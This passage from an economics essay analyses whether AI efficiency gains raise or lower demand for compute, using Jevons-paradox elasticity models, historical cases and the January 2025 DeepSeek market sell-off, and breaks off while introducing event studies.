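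Compute may also be a small part of what a task costs the customer. Suppose a law firm spends $1 for a model to check a contract and $1 for a clerk to review the result. If the model becomes ten times cheaper to run, the total falls from $2.00 to $1.10, a cut of 45%. If demand for checked contracts has an elasticity of 1.5, the firm then checks about 2.5 times as many contracts but uses only about a quarter of the original compute. The elasticity of demand can therefore be high for the finished service and low for compute.

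An elasticity above 1 cannot last forever, because people eventually have enough of a thing. If the elasticity stayed at 1.5, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would raise use almost 32,000-fold. Early gains may open up new uses, while later ones mostly make existing uses cheaper. An investor therefore cannot safely apply an elasticity measured in a technology's first years to the next ten years.

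Demand usually responds more in the long run than in the short run because new uses take time to develop. An efficiency gain can therefore lower compute use before raising it, and a chipmaker would have to survive the drop to benefit from the later growth. With an elasticity of 0.5 in the first year and 1.5 in the end, a sudden tenfold gain would first cut compute use to about a third and later raise it to about three times its original level.

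### When chips are scarce

So far we have held the price of compute, *w*, fixed, as if suppliers could provide any amount at the same cost. In practice, a rush of orders can raise the price of chips, memory and electricity, and higher prices deter some customers. Let *η* be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which suppliers increase the quantity of compute they provide when its price rises by 1%.

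Suppose efficiency rises by 1% and the price of compute changes by *x* per cent. Demand for compute then changes by (*ε* − 1) − *εx* per cent, and supply by *ηx* per cent. Setting the two equal gives

x = (ε − 1) / (ε + η),

and multiplying by *η* gives the change in compute use for each one per cent of efficiency:

η(ε − 1) / (ε + η).

With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a 1% gain in efficiency has these effects:

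| Supply elasticity | Compute use | Price of compute | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply at a fixed price | +0.50% | 0 | +0.50% |
| 2 | +0.29% | +0.14% | +0.43% |
| 0.5 | +0.13% | +0.25% | +0.38% |
| 0 (no additional supply) | 0 | +0.33% | +0.33% |

Scarcity makes the increase in compute use smaller but cannot turn it into a decrease, because the direction of the change still depends only on whether *ε* is above 1. Scarcity also changes who benefits, because when suppliers can't add chips, greater efficiency lets the owners of existing chips charge more but doesn't increase the number of chips. Shareholders in a chip company may therefore gain from the Jevons effect even when its factories are full.

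The losses are larger if demand is inelastic. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips, the price of compute falls by 1% for every 1% gain in efficiency, so a sudden tenfold gain would leave chip owners with a tenth of their rental income. The same gain would roughly double that income if the elasticity were 1.5. In the short run the stock is close to fixed, since chip owners have already paid for their machines and nobody can quickly expand or shrink the world's supply.

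### Whether AI can replace human work

An elasticity describes how buyers respond but doesn't explain why. In *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, Narayanan and Pace (2025) derive the elasticity from how easily AI can replace people. In their model, customers divide a fixed budget between AI work and human work. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how far they switch. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, customers raise the ratio of AI work to human work by *σ*%.

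With the price of human work set at 1 and the price of AI work at *p*, the share of the budget that goes to AI is

r = 1 / (1 + p^(σ−1)),

and the price elasticity of demand for AI work is

ε = σ − (σ − 1) × r.

This elasticity lies between *σ* and 1. If *σ* is below 1, AI and human work are complements, so a customer who buys more of one also needs more of the other. The price elasticity is then also below 1, and the paradox cannot occur however cheap AI becomes. For example, if *σ* is 0.5 and AI costs a tenth as much as human work, the customer spends only 24% of the budget on AI, and the price elasticity is 0.62.

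If *σ* is above 1, price cuts raise total spending on AI, but by less and less. If *σ* is 2 and AI starts at half the human price, it receives 67% of the budget. A tenfold price cut raises its share to 95%. Customers then buy 14 times as much AI work, and if each unit needs a tenth of the compute, compute use rises by 43%. Another tenfold cut raises the share to 99.5% and adds less than 5% to compute use. Once AI has the whole budget, there is no human work left to displace, the elasticity reaches 1, and further efficiency no longer changes compute use.

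Narayanan and Pace also assume that AI becomes a better substitute over time, with *σ* rising linearly as effective compute grows exponentially. They tentatively suggest a growth rate of about 1 a year on a logarithmic scale, taken from Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, and a sensitivity of about 0.05. Together, these values would raise *σ* from 0 to 1 in 20 years. This calculation is too unreliable to use as a forecast, because the growth rate leaves out better hardware and larger investment, and the sensitivity is based on how fast models' prediction errors shrink, which is very different from how readily an employer replaces a clerk. But it shows that cheap AI alone does not cause the paradox in this model.

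The model covers AI services, not chips. The compute figures above assume that the price of AI work falls in proportion to the compute it needs. If the price falls because developers accept lower profit margins, customers buy more AI work but each task needs as much compute as before, so chip demand rises as much as use does. Narayanan and Pace also hold the price of human work constant, although workers who compete with AI might accept lower pay, which would slow the switch to AI.

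The budget is fixed in the model too. Narayanan and Pace acknowledge that if AI made people richer, its use could keep growing after it had captured the whole market. Economists are divided on how likely that is. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports a poll of its American and European panels on whether adopting AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The votes, weighted by each economist's confidence, came out almost the same on both sides of the Atlantic:

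| Panel | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

Daron Acemoglu of MIT was among those who disagreed, arguing that applications that could substantially raise productivity did not exist yet. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. The panels did not vote on the Jevons paradox, and rapid income growth is only one way compute use could rise.

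### Coal and lighting

British coal output grew from 20 million tonnes a year before the railways to 120 million by 1860, according to *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025), an essay on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific Internet address registry. Steam engines became far more efficient over the same decades. But Britain's population, railways and exports also grew, so some of the increase would have happened even with the old engines.

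The Scottish iron figures raise the same difficulty. Under the formula, a threefold gain in efficiency raises coal use tenfold only if the elasticity is about 3.1, or higher if coal was only part of the cost of iron. That would be an extraordinarily strong response to price alone. A source that Jevons quoted credited the preheated blast with only "some part" of the iron trade's growth.

*Understanding the Jevons Paradox* (York and McGee, 2012) separates the observation that efficiency and consumption often rise together from the claim that efficiency causes the rise in consumption. *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (Fix, 2024) goes further, claiming that efficiency generally stimulates resource use and that the evidence for this is overwhelming. The evidence on cars is hard to reconcile with such a general rule, at least for a single product. It would fit better if drivers spent the money they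 saved on other things that use energy, as Jevons expected of cheap iron, but that effect is much harder to measure.

*William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1936, called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated". Britain never ran out of coal. Output peaked at about 280 million tonnes in 1913 and then fell for decades, while other fuels replaced coal in many uses. Jevons had dismissed the idea that a substitute would be found. Even a correct forecast of demand for power would have misled a coal mine owner, because other fuels met much of that demand. A company that makes one kind of AI chip faces a similar risk, since other kinds could meet the demand for computing.

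Lighting offers a longer record. *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that a Babylonian oil lamp gave about 0.06 lumens of light per watt, against up to 110 for a modern LED. People responded to this 1,800-fold gain by using it to light the night. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) reports that in Britain, between 1800 and 2000, the price of light fell to less than a three-thousandth of its former level, and each person used about 6,500 times as much.

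Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled. If lower prices had caused all of the increase in use, the elasticity would be a little above 1. But incomes also rose 15-fold over those two centuries, and richer people would have bought more light at any price. If use grows in proportion to income, higher incomes explain a factor of 15 in the increase and lower prices the remaining factor of 430. The elasticity is then about 0.76, below the threshold for the paradox. In later work Fouquet and Pearson found that the elasticity rose above 1 in the nineteenth century and fell below 1 in the twentieth, when most homes already had good light.

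### Data centres and optical fibre

In computing, efficiency has held energy use down. Masanet and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that the computing done in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use barely rose. US data centres used 74 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2010 and 80 in 2019, according to the energy analysts Enverus. The International Energy Agency attributed the flat trend to better equipment and cloud services, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*.

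Enverus presents its figures as an instance of the Jevons paradox, with demand for computing growing in proportion to efficiency. By the usual definition, that would be a rebound of exactly 100%, the borderline at which efficiency saves no energy. But the figures are also consistent with efficiency having saved energy. Computing per unit of energy rose about 6.5-fold while energy use stayed flat, so total computing also rose about 6.5-fold. If the elasticity was 1, cheaper computing caused all of that growth, and energy use would have been flat even without the efficiency gains. If it was 0.5, cheaper computing raised use only 2.5-fold, and a further 2.5-fold increase came from things like smartphones and video streaming, which people would have taken up anyway. In that case, energy use would have risen 2.5-fold without the efficiency gains.

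Electricity is also only one of the costs of computing, so this record is not enough to determine how elastic demand for chips is. It does show that efficiency can keep up with rapidly growing use for most of a decade. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, recall that forecasters in the dot-com years wrongly predicted a surge in energy use, partly because they overlooked improvements in data centres. Some AI researchers expected a similar outcome for AI. A 2022 paper by Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink".

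Luccioni and colleagues think it highly plausible that more efficient AI will use more resources in total, and they warn against assuming that the earlier pattern will hold. That pattern has already ended for data centres as a whole. Brookings reports that their electricity use has grown by about 12% a year since 2017, to about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Chips kept improving over that period, so either efficiency gains slowed or demand grew faster, for reasons that include AI.

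Investors in the optical-fibre boom of the late 1990s lost a lot of money even though they were right that demand would grow. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, which multiplied the data each cable could carry. Internet traffic grew fast, but telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay cables for even faster growth. Capacity grew faster than traffic, and the price of carrying data collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002, although accounting fraud contributed to WorldCom's fall.

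If traffic quadruples while each fibre carries ten times as much, the world needs 60% fewer fibres. Anyone who looked only at traffic would have missed that fall in demand. A glut of AI chips would probably clear faster than a glut of fibre, because cables can stay useful for decades, while Luccioni and colleagues put the life of a GPU at about five years in theory and less in practice. Chipmakers could therefore expect replacement orders sooner, but the owners of the surplus chips would have less time to earn their money back.

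### Satya Nadella's post and its critics

Jevons warned that Britain would exhaust its coal sooner. In January 2025, technology executives used his argument to reassure investors. As Nvidia's shares fell, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket", and it would become a commodity that people could not get enough of. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote soon afterwards that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year and that lower prices led to much more use.

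Both men predicted more use of AI, but use can rise while total compute falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold efficiency gain more than triples use but cuts compute by about two-thirds. Nadella's prediction could therefore come true even if Nvidia's customers ordered fewer chips.

Both also ran companies that needed investors to stay confident in large data-centre budgets. *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* calls the reasoning self-serving but finds some truth in it. The Kent Clark Center's column *Coal, AI & Jevons* is more sceptical, calling the idea that demand will grow by as much as the industry needs "at best, questionable". It also points out that investors had priced technology companies' shares for near-monopoly profits, which DeepSeek's arrival made less likely. On this view, Microsoft's shareholders could lose even if Nadella is right about demand, because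 sellers of a commodity seldom earn high margins.

Madhavi Venkatesan, an economist at Northeastern University, says the industry has left out Jevons's main concern. She told Northeastern Global News (2025) that the paradox is about demand using up a limited resource, and that discussions of AI efficiency rarely mention the resources AI uses. Her point is more about the environment than chip sales, but limited supplies of electricity or memory would also hold back the growth investors hope for.

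The Jevons paradox applies when lower prices release demand that already existed. The APNIC essay questions whether customer demand is driving the construction of data centres. It suggests that the largest companies may instead be building ahead of demand, to occupy the market before any competitor can raise enough money to challenge them. If so, an investor can learn little about the elasticity of demand from rising chip orders, and the orders could stop when the companies feel secure or run short of cash.

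By 2026 the argument had shifted from forecasts to actual spending. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw the "Jevons paradox in action". The price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Because the two figures cover different periods, we cannot tell from them how much of the new spending was a response to lower prices.

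Some customers limit their AI spending. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Rogelberg. A customer that always spends up to a fixed cap has an elasticity of exactly 1, so if tokens become 10 times cheaper, it buys 10 times as many and pays the same. Its demand for compute then stays level as efficiency improves, unless it raises the cap.

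Analysts at the consulting firm Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used grew by 450%. They attributed the growth partly to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks and use more tokens per request. They also found that companies felt compelled to upgrade to better models instead of keeping the old ones and saving money.

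## Why AI developers may spend training savings on larger models

An AI developer chooses how capable its product will be as well as how much to produce, so it can spend training savings on a better model. In Jevons's day, the owner of a more efficient blast furnace could change how much pig iron to make, but the product stayed much the same.

### Choosing the size of a training run

Suppose a developer buys *C* units of compute for a training run at a price of *w* each. With algorithmic efficiency *A*, the run amounts to *A·C* of effective compute. Let *V*(*A·C*) stand for everything the developer expects to earn from the model, after the cost of serving customers but before the cost of training. The developer picks *C* to maximise

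V(A·C) − wC.

It should keep adding compute until the last unit earns only what it costs, which happens when A × V′(A·C) = w. Multiplying both sides by *C* gives

wC = (A·C) × V′(A·C).

The developer's best training budget is about 100 times what it would gain from 1% more effective compute. When training becomes more efficient, the developer always chooses a run with more effective compute, so its budget rises only if an extra 1% is worth more in a large run than in a small one.

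If value rises with the logarithm of effective compute, V = k ln(A·C), an extra 1% is worth the same in a run of any size. The budget then equals *k*, and efficiency has no effect on it. If value rises as a power *θ* of effective compute, V = k(A·C)^θ with *θ* between 0 and 1, an extra 1% is worth more in a larger run. Solving for *C* gives

C = (kθ/w)^(1/(1−θ)) × A^(θ/(1−θ)).

The same exponent on *A* applies when value approaches a ceiling *M*, as in V = M − k(A·C)^θ with a negative *θ*. A developer that had planned to spend $100 million on a run would respond to a tenfold efficiency gain as follows:

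| How value depends on effective compute | New budget | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches a ceiling, θ = −0.5 | $46 million | × 4.6 |
| Logarithm | $100 million | × 10 |
| Power, θ = 0.2 | $178 million | × 18 |
| Power, θ = 0.5 | $1 billion | × 100 |

The developer trains a better model in every row, even when it cuts its budget by more than half. With a *θ* of 0.2, ten times the effective compute makes a model worth 58% more, and with a *θ* of 0.5, it makes the model worth 3.2 times as much. The price elasticity of demand for effective compute is 1/(1 − *θ*), so any positive *θ* meets the condition for the Jevons paradox.

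Because training is a fixed cost, having twice as many similar customers would double *k* and, in the logarithmic case, the training budget. If cheaper inference attracts more users, it can therefore raise spending on training even where cheaper training would not.

### Altman's three observations

Sam Altman also argued for investment in *Three Observations*, his February 2025 post predicting that lower prices would lead to much more use. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, and that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He concluded from the third observation that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

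The first observation does not imply that developers will spend more. If intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute and each additional unit of intelligence is worth the same, the logarithmic row of the table applies, and a tenfold saving leaves the budget unchanged. If each additional unit is worth less than the last, the budget falls.

Altman's conclusion therefore depends on how value rises with intelligence. Ordinary exponential growth would be enough to support it, because the exponential of a logarithm is a power. If *I* = ln(*A·C*), then e^(θI) = (A·C)^θ. Super-exponential growth is a much stronger claim, since each step in intelligence would raise value by a larger percentage than the last, until tenfold more effective compute made a model more than ten times as valuable. At that point *θ* exceeds 1 and the formula no longer gives a best size for the run. The developer should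 spend all the money it can raise, so efficiency no longer affects the size of the budget.

Altman supports his claim about prices with the 150-fold fall in the price of a token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but he offers no measurement for his claim about value. Socioeconomic value is also different from a developer's income. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. If AI's socioeconomic value grows with effective compute at an exponent of 0.5, but the developer's share of that value halves with each tenfold increase in effective compute, the exponent for the developer's income is only 0.2. A tenfold saving then raises the developer's budget by 78%, rather than multiplying it by ten.

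### Amodei's argument that savings go into smarter models

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that companies usually respond to savings by spending more on training. In his example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency, which he calls a 2x "compute multiplier", would then cut the cost of the 60% model to $50 million. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10.

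With a tenfold multiplier, a company that had budgeted $100 million could stay at 60% for $10 million or reach 80% for the full $100 million. Amodei expected companies to choose the better model because greater intelligence is so valuable. In his view, people who expect chip demand to fall picture AI as "a single thing of constant quality".

Amodei gave two versions of this prediction in the essay, writing in one passage that efficiency gains typically cause companies to spend more, and in another that companies use the gains to train smarter models "for the same huge cost" they had already planned. The second version matches the logarithmic case. It would reassure an investor who feared a collapse in chip orders, but it gives no reason to raise a forecast of those orders.

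Whether spending rises depends on how much customers would pay for the next improvement. Amodei suggested that another tenfold increase in training might take a model from an undergraduate's skill to a PhD's. If the better model earned the developer 50% more, *θ* would be about 0.18 and a tenfold saving would raise the training budget by 64%. In his coding example, two more tenfold steps from the $100 million model would solve every task, so a larger run after that would be profitable only if the model could do other kinds of work.

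Amodei knew Anthropic's budgets first-hand, so he was well placed to describe how one company uses its savings. But he also needed investors to keep paying for Anthropic's larger models.

### Epoch AI's case for higher spending

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written in the weeks after R1's release, reaches Amodei's conclusion without relying on the Jevons paradox. It notes that most studies of modern energy markets find rebounds below 100%, and that no economic law requires AI to follow the pattern Jevons described for coal. It gives two other reasons to expect more spending.

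The performance effect makes a large training run more rewarding, because a better method produces a more capable model from the same compute. The substitution effect is the replacement of other inputs, such as human labour, by cheaper and better AI. The essay also describes an access effect, which lets more developers reach an existing level of capability. Distillation mostly has this last effect. But Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's compressed attention, shared expert and method of balancing work between experts to improve even the largest models, which would encourage leading developers to train on more compute than they had planned.

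As evidence, the essay cites a more than thousandfold rise in spending on AI compute during a decade of rapid algorithmic progress. It says the rise contradicts the view that efficiency lowers spending. But as with British coal, the rise could have other causes, such as better chips and more enthusiastic investors.

Conventional computing is a less encouraging precedent. The essay cites Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell to about 0.6%, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that consumers had bought most of the devices they could use, since a second mobile phone is worth little to someone who already has one.

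In the essay, Epoch AI expects AI to escape this pattern if it can do most human work. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, so if businesses spent as much on compute as they now spend on wages, computing's share of GDP would rise a hundredfold. Epoch AI accepts that further efficiency would lower spending if AI stalled at the level of a chatbot. Developers have since sold agents that carry out long tasks, which supports the essay's premise that AI would be used for new kinds of work, though the agents are still far from replacing the whole workforce.

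### How developers divide their compute

The run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The budgets for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before their stock market listings.

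| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough estimates, because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what an hour on them cost. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to 12.2%.

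Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. If final training runs alone had become ten times cheaper that year, OpenAI's $7 billion compute bill would have fallen by only 6%. If OpenAI had instead put twice as much compute into its final runs and changed nothing else, the bill would have risen by 7%.

Developers can also spend training savings on experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past research which found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, and that researchers could not simply find them in small models and scale them up. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that the compute used for the most demanding innovations doubles every year. But half of the innovations he catalogued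 would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Many useful ideas therefore take little compute to find, and a developer can keep improving without spending its whole saving on experiments.

The compute used in a model's final training run is a poor measure of a developer's total demand, which can rise even as final runs use less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5 took less compute in its final run. OpenAI had found it more rewarding to improve post-training, and competition left it little time to scale up the new methods. Yet its spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

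That increase gives a rough upper estimate of *θ*. In the power case, spending grows with the ratio *A/w*, so cheaper chips have the same effect as better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold in a year and hardware price-performance improved by 49%, the ratio rose about 4.5-fold. *θ* would have to be about 0.28 for that alone to raise spending by 80%. OpenAI also gained users and new capital, which would have raised its spending anyway, so the true value may be lower. A chip shortage would have held spending down and made the estimate too low.

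Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using more of it for research in 2024. Anthropic still used more compute for research than for inference in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

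### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A new training method can create demand for compute even if its first use is cheap. The reinforcement-learning stage of R1 cost very little, but Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were working quickly to increase spending on such training to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Each company had a reason to keep scaling until further gains became expensive.

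Developers can also spend more on inference to get more capability, because a reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer. Altman's first observation covers the resources used to run a model as well as to train it. The developer or customer chooses how much to spend on each request, just as the developer does for a training run. If the value of an answer rises with the logarithm of the amount of reasoning, making tokens ten times cheaper leads to ten times as many tokens per request, so the cost per request stays the same. Zhu's finding that the cost of a task has stopped falling is consistent with this, although customers may also have moved on to harder tasks.

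A larger training budget can raise inference costs too. If a developer uses ten times as much physical compute and divides the increase evenly between parameters and training text, the model has 3.2 times as many parameters. Each token then takes 3.2 times as much arithmetic to produce, unless the developer makes the model sparser.

### When a saving would lower spending or leave it unchanged

An efficiency gain will raise training spending only if small improvements in prediction make a model much more useful, for example by letting it finish jobs it could previously only partly complete. Narayanan and Pace cite research in which a language model's prediction error falls as compute rises, with an exponent of about 0.05. If a developer's income rose in direct proportion to the fall in error, *θ* would be −0.05 and a tenfold efficiency gain would cut the training budget by about 10%.

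A shortage of good training text could also limit the return on larger runs. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, increasing the model's size does not reduce the part of the error that depends on the amount of text. Developers can generate synthetic data or rely more on reinforcement learning, but these methods work better for mathematics and code than for tasks that are hard to grade.

Some methods save less compute as models grow, and others save more. Suppose the gain from a method is proportional to C^γ. In the logarithmic case, the best budget is k(1 + γ). If γ is −0.2, the method lowers spending by 20%, because it favours small runs. If γ is 0.2, it raises spending by 20%. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that most of the innovations they tested gave small gains at any scale, while a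 few whose gains grow with compute account for most of the progress. If that pattern continues, the most important savings will favour larger runs.

Many customers may be content with a small model. A company that uses AI to sort invoices has little reason to pay for a better model once its current one rarely makes mistakes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open-weight models able to run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, so a developer that stops improving its model soon has to compete with models customers can run themselves. It can respond by training a better model, and competition may push it to do so even when the return is poor. Or it can improve the software around the model, which takes much less compute.

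Limited funding can stop a developer from spending as much as the formula recommends. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors are more likely to fund growth in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before funding the next step. A developer that already spends all it can raise will use a saving to train a better model on the same budget. Its chip orders will rise only if that model increases revenue or attracts more investment.

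Long contracts have a similar effect. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's compute deals that start in 2026 or 2027 at $417 billion, and some last 20 years. For capacity that Anthropic cannot cancel, *w* in the formula is close to zero, so a cheaper training method could reduce only the orders it has not yet placed.

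## The January 2025 sell-off after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released V3 and its $5.576 million cost figure on 26 December 2024. The figure had been freely available for a month when Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025. Nvidia's shares rose in the week DeepSeek released R1.

### From the V3 report to the last weekend of January

DeepSeek was already publicly known in early January. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, praised the company on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January, according to a MarketWatch article reposted on a semiconductor forum as *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*. DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when American exchanges were closed for a holiday and Donald Trump was being sworn in as president.

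The biggest AI news on Wall Street that week was about plans to increase spending. Trump announced Stargate, a private venture led by SoftBank and OpenAI, with Oracle as a partner, that would invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. AI-related shares rallied on Wednesday 22 January, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *China’s DeepSeek prompts global sell-off in AI-linked stocks*. On Friday, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest up to $65 billion in 2025. Nvidia shares closed that day at about $143.

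DeepSeek reached a much wider public over the weekend. Its free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store on Sunday 26 January, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that started the space race.

### Jeffrey Emanuel's essay

An essay titled "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock" also spread that weekend. Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former hedge-fund analyst, spent Friday writing its nearly 12,000 words. Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. Emanuel told MarketWatch that he had never shorted Nvidia himself and was very optimistic about AI. However, he doubted that Nvidia could keep its unusually high profits.

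Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, lists the advantages that Emanuel thought protected Nvidia's profits. They included reliable drivers, the CUDA software that most AI programmers use, and fast links between chips. Emanuel also saw threats to those profits. Nvidia's largest customers were designing their own chips, AMD was improving its drivers, and developers might run short of good training text.

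DeepSeek was only one part of Emanuel's argument, but it was the part people quoted. The Felder Report, an investment newsletter, reproduced his claim that DeepSeek had matched other models at about 1/45th of the compute cost, which suggested the industry was "massively over-provisioning" computing. That roughly 45-fold gap is far larger than the 11-fold gap in GPU-hours between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Emanuel also acknowledged that reasoning models would increase demand for chips.

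His point about valuation did not depend on the exact ratio. Nvidia traded at 56 times its annual earnings because investors expected many years of high and growing profits. In the earlier example, the chip designer's shares are worth $100 because investors expect $10 of profit a year forever. If they instead expect $10 a year for only three years and a third of that each year afterwards, the shares are worth about $50.

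Emanuel's website had 35 readers on Saturday morning and 1,500 at a time by that night. Investors with millions of followers shared the essay, and the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine later called it a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever". Emanuel noticed that more of his readers were in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city, and he guessed that Nvidia employees had sold shares they had held for years. He had no trading records to support this, and many people in San Jose work for other technology companies. The essay, the app's success and the press coverage all spread over the same weekend, so it is impossible to tell from share prices how much each contributed to the sell-off.

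### Monday 27 January

The selling began in Asia and moved through Europe, where ASML lost about 7%. Nvidia was down 11% before trading opened in New York, according to FXStreet (2025). It kept falling and closed at $118.50, down 17%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that no company had ever lost so much value in a day.

The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 9.1% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. Yet 351 S&P 500 companies rose, according to an Associated Press report in the Milwaukee Independent. The index fell anyway because it gives bigger companies more weight, and a few of the losses were very large.

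The table combines that report's prices with those from Taboga, Carew and colleagues, Tom's Hardware, and Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*.

| Business | Share-price change on 27 January |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia −17.0%; Broadcom and Arm down more than 10% |
| Power producers | Vistra −28.3%, Constellation −20.8% |
| Power equipment | GE Vernova −21.5%, Siemens Energy about −19% |
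| Data-centre equipment | Vertiv −27% at midday |
| Stargate partners | SoftBank −8.3%; Oracle down more than 10% |
| Hyperscalers | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9% |
| Device makers | Apple +3.3%, Xiaomi +0.7% |
| Chinese internet companies | Alibaba +2.9%, Tencent +1.4% |

Vistra fell further than Nvidia, even though power companies receive only a modest share of AI spending. Its shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of electricity. Vistra and Constellation also sell much of their power at market prices, so their profits are sensitive to demand. If a producer sells a megawatt-hour for $50 and spends $40 to generate it, a drop in the price to $47 cuts its profit by 30%. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power, which earn most of their income at prices set by regulators, all rose that day.

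Funds showed the same pattern. A fund of uranium and nuclear companies lost 11.1%, while the largest AI fund, which also holds companies that use AI, lost only 2.7%.

### Why buyers of compute could gain

Using less compute reduces revenue for the companies that sell it and costs for the companies that buy it. Suppose a software company has revenue of $100 million and spends $20 million on compute and $60 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $20 million. If its compute bill halves and it keeps its prices, its profit rises by 50% to $30 million. If competitors force it to lower its prices, its customers get the saving instead.

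Meta was in a similar position. It planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year, partly on AI for its own services, and did not run a large business renting out computing power. It could also copy DeepSeek's published methods. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon also buy accelerators but rent many of them out, so lower computing needs could reduce both their costs and their revenue. Microsoft and Alphabet also had stakes in developers or models that DeepSeek competed with.

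Apple had spent much less on AI, and worries that it was behind had hurt its shares in 2024. If good models were becoming cheap, Apple could buy or copy models it had not built. Deutsche Bank noted that hardware companies' shares fell most, followed by those of hyperscalers, while shares in some companies that use AI rose because investors expected cheaper models to help them.

But some of the gains may have had little to do with compute costs. The CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, reported that health care, consumer staples, financial and property companies held up best. Investors who sold AI shares may have moved the money into Apple because it seemed safer.

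### How an event study works

A share's price change combines news about the company with whatever moved the whole market that day. Economists separate the two with an event study, which compares the share's actual return with an estimate of what it would have been without the news. The simplest version, the market model, assumes that

R_it = α_i + β_i × R_mt + ε_it,

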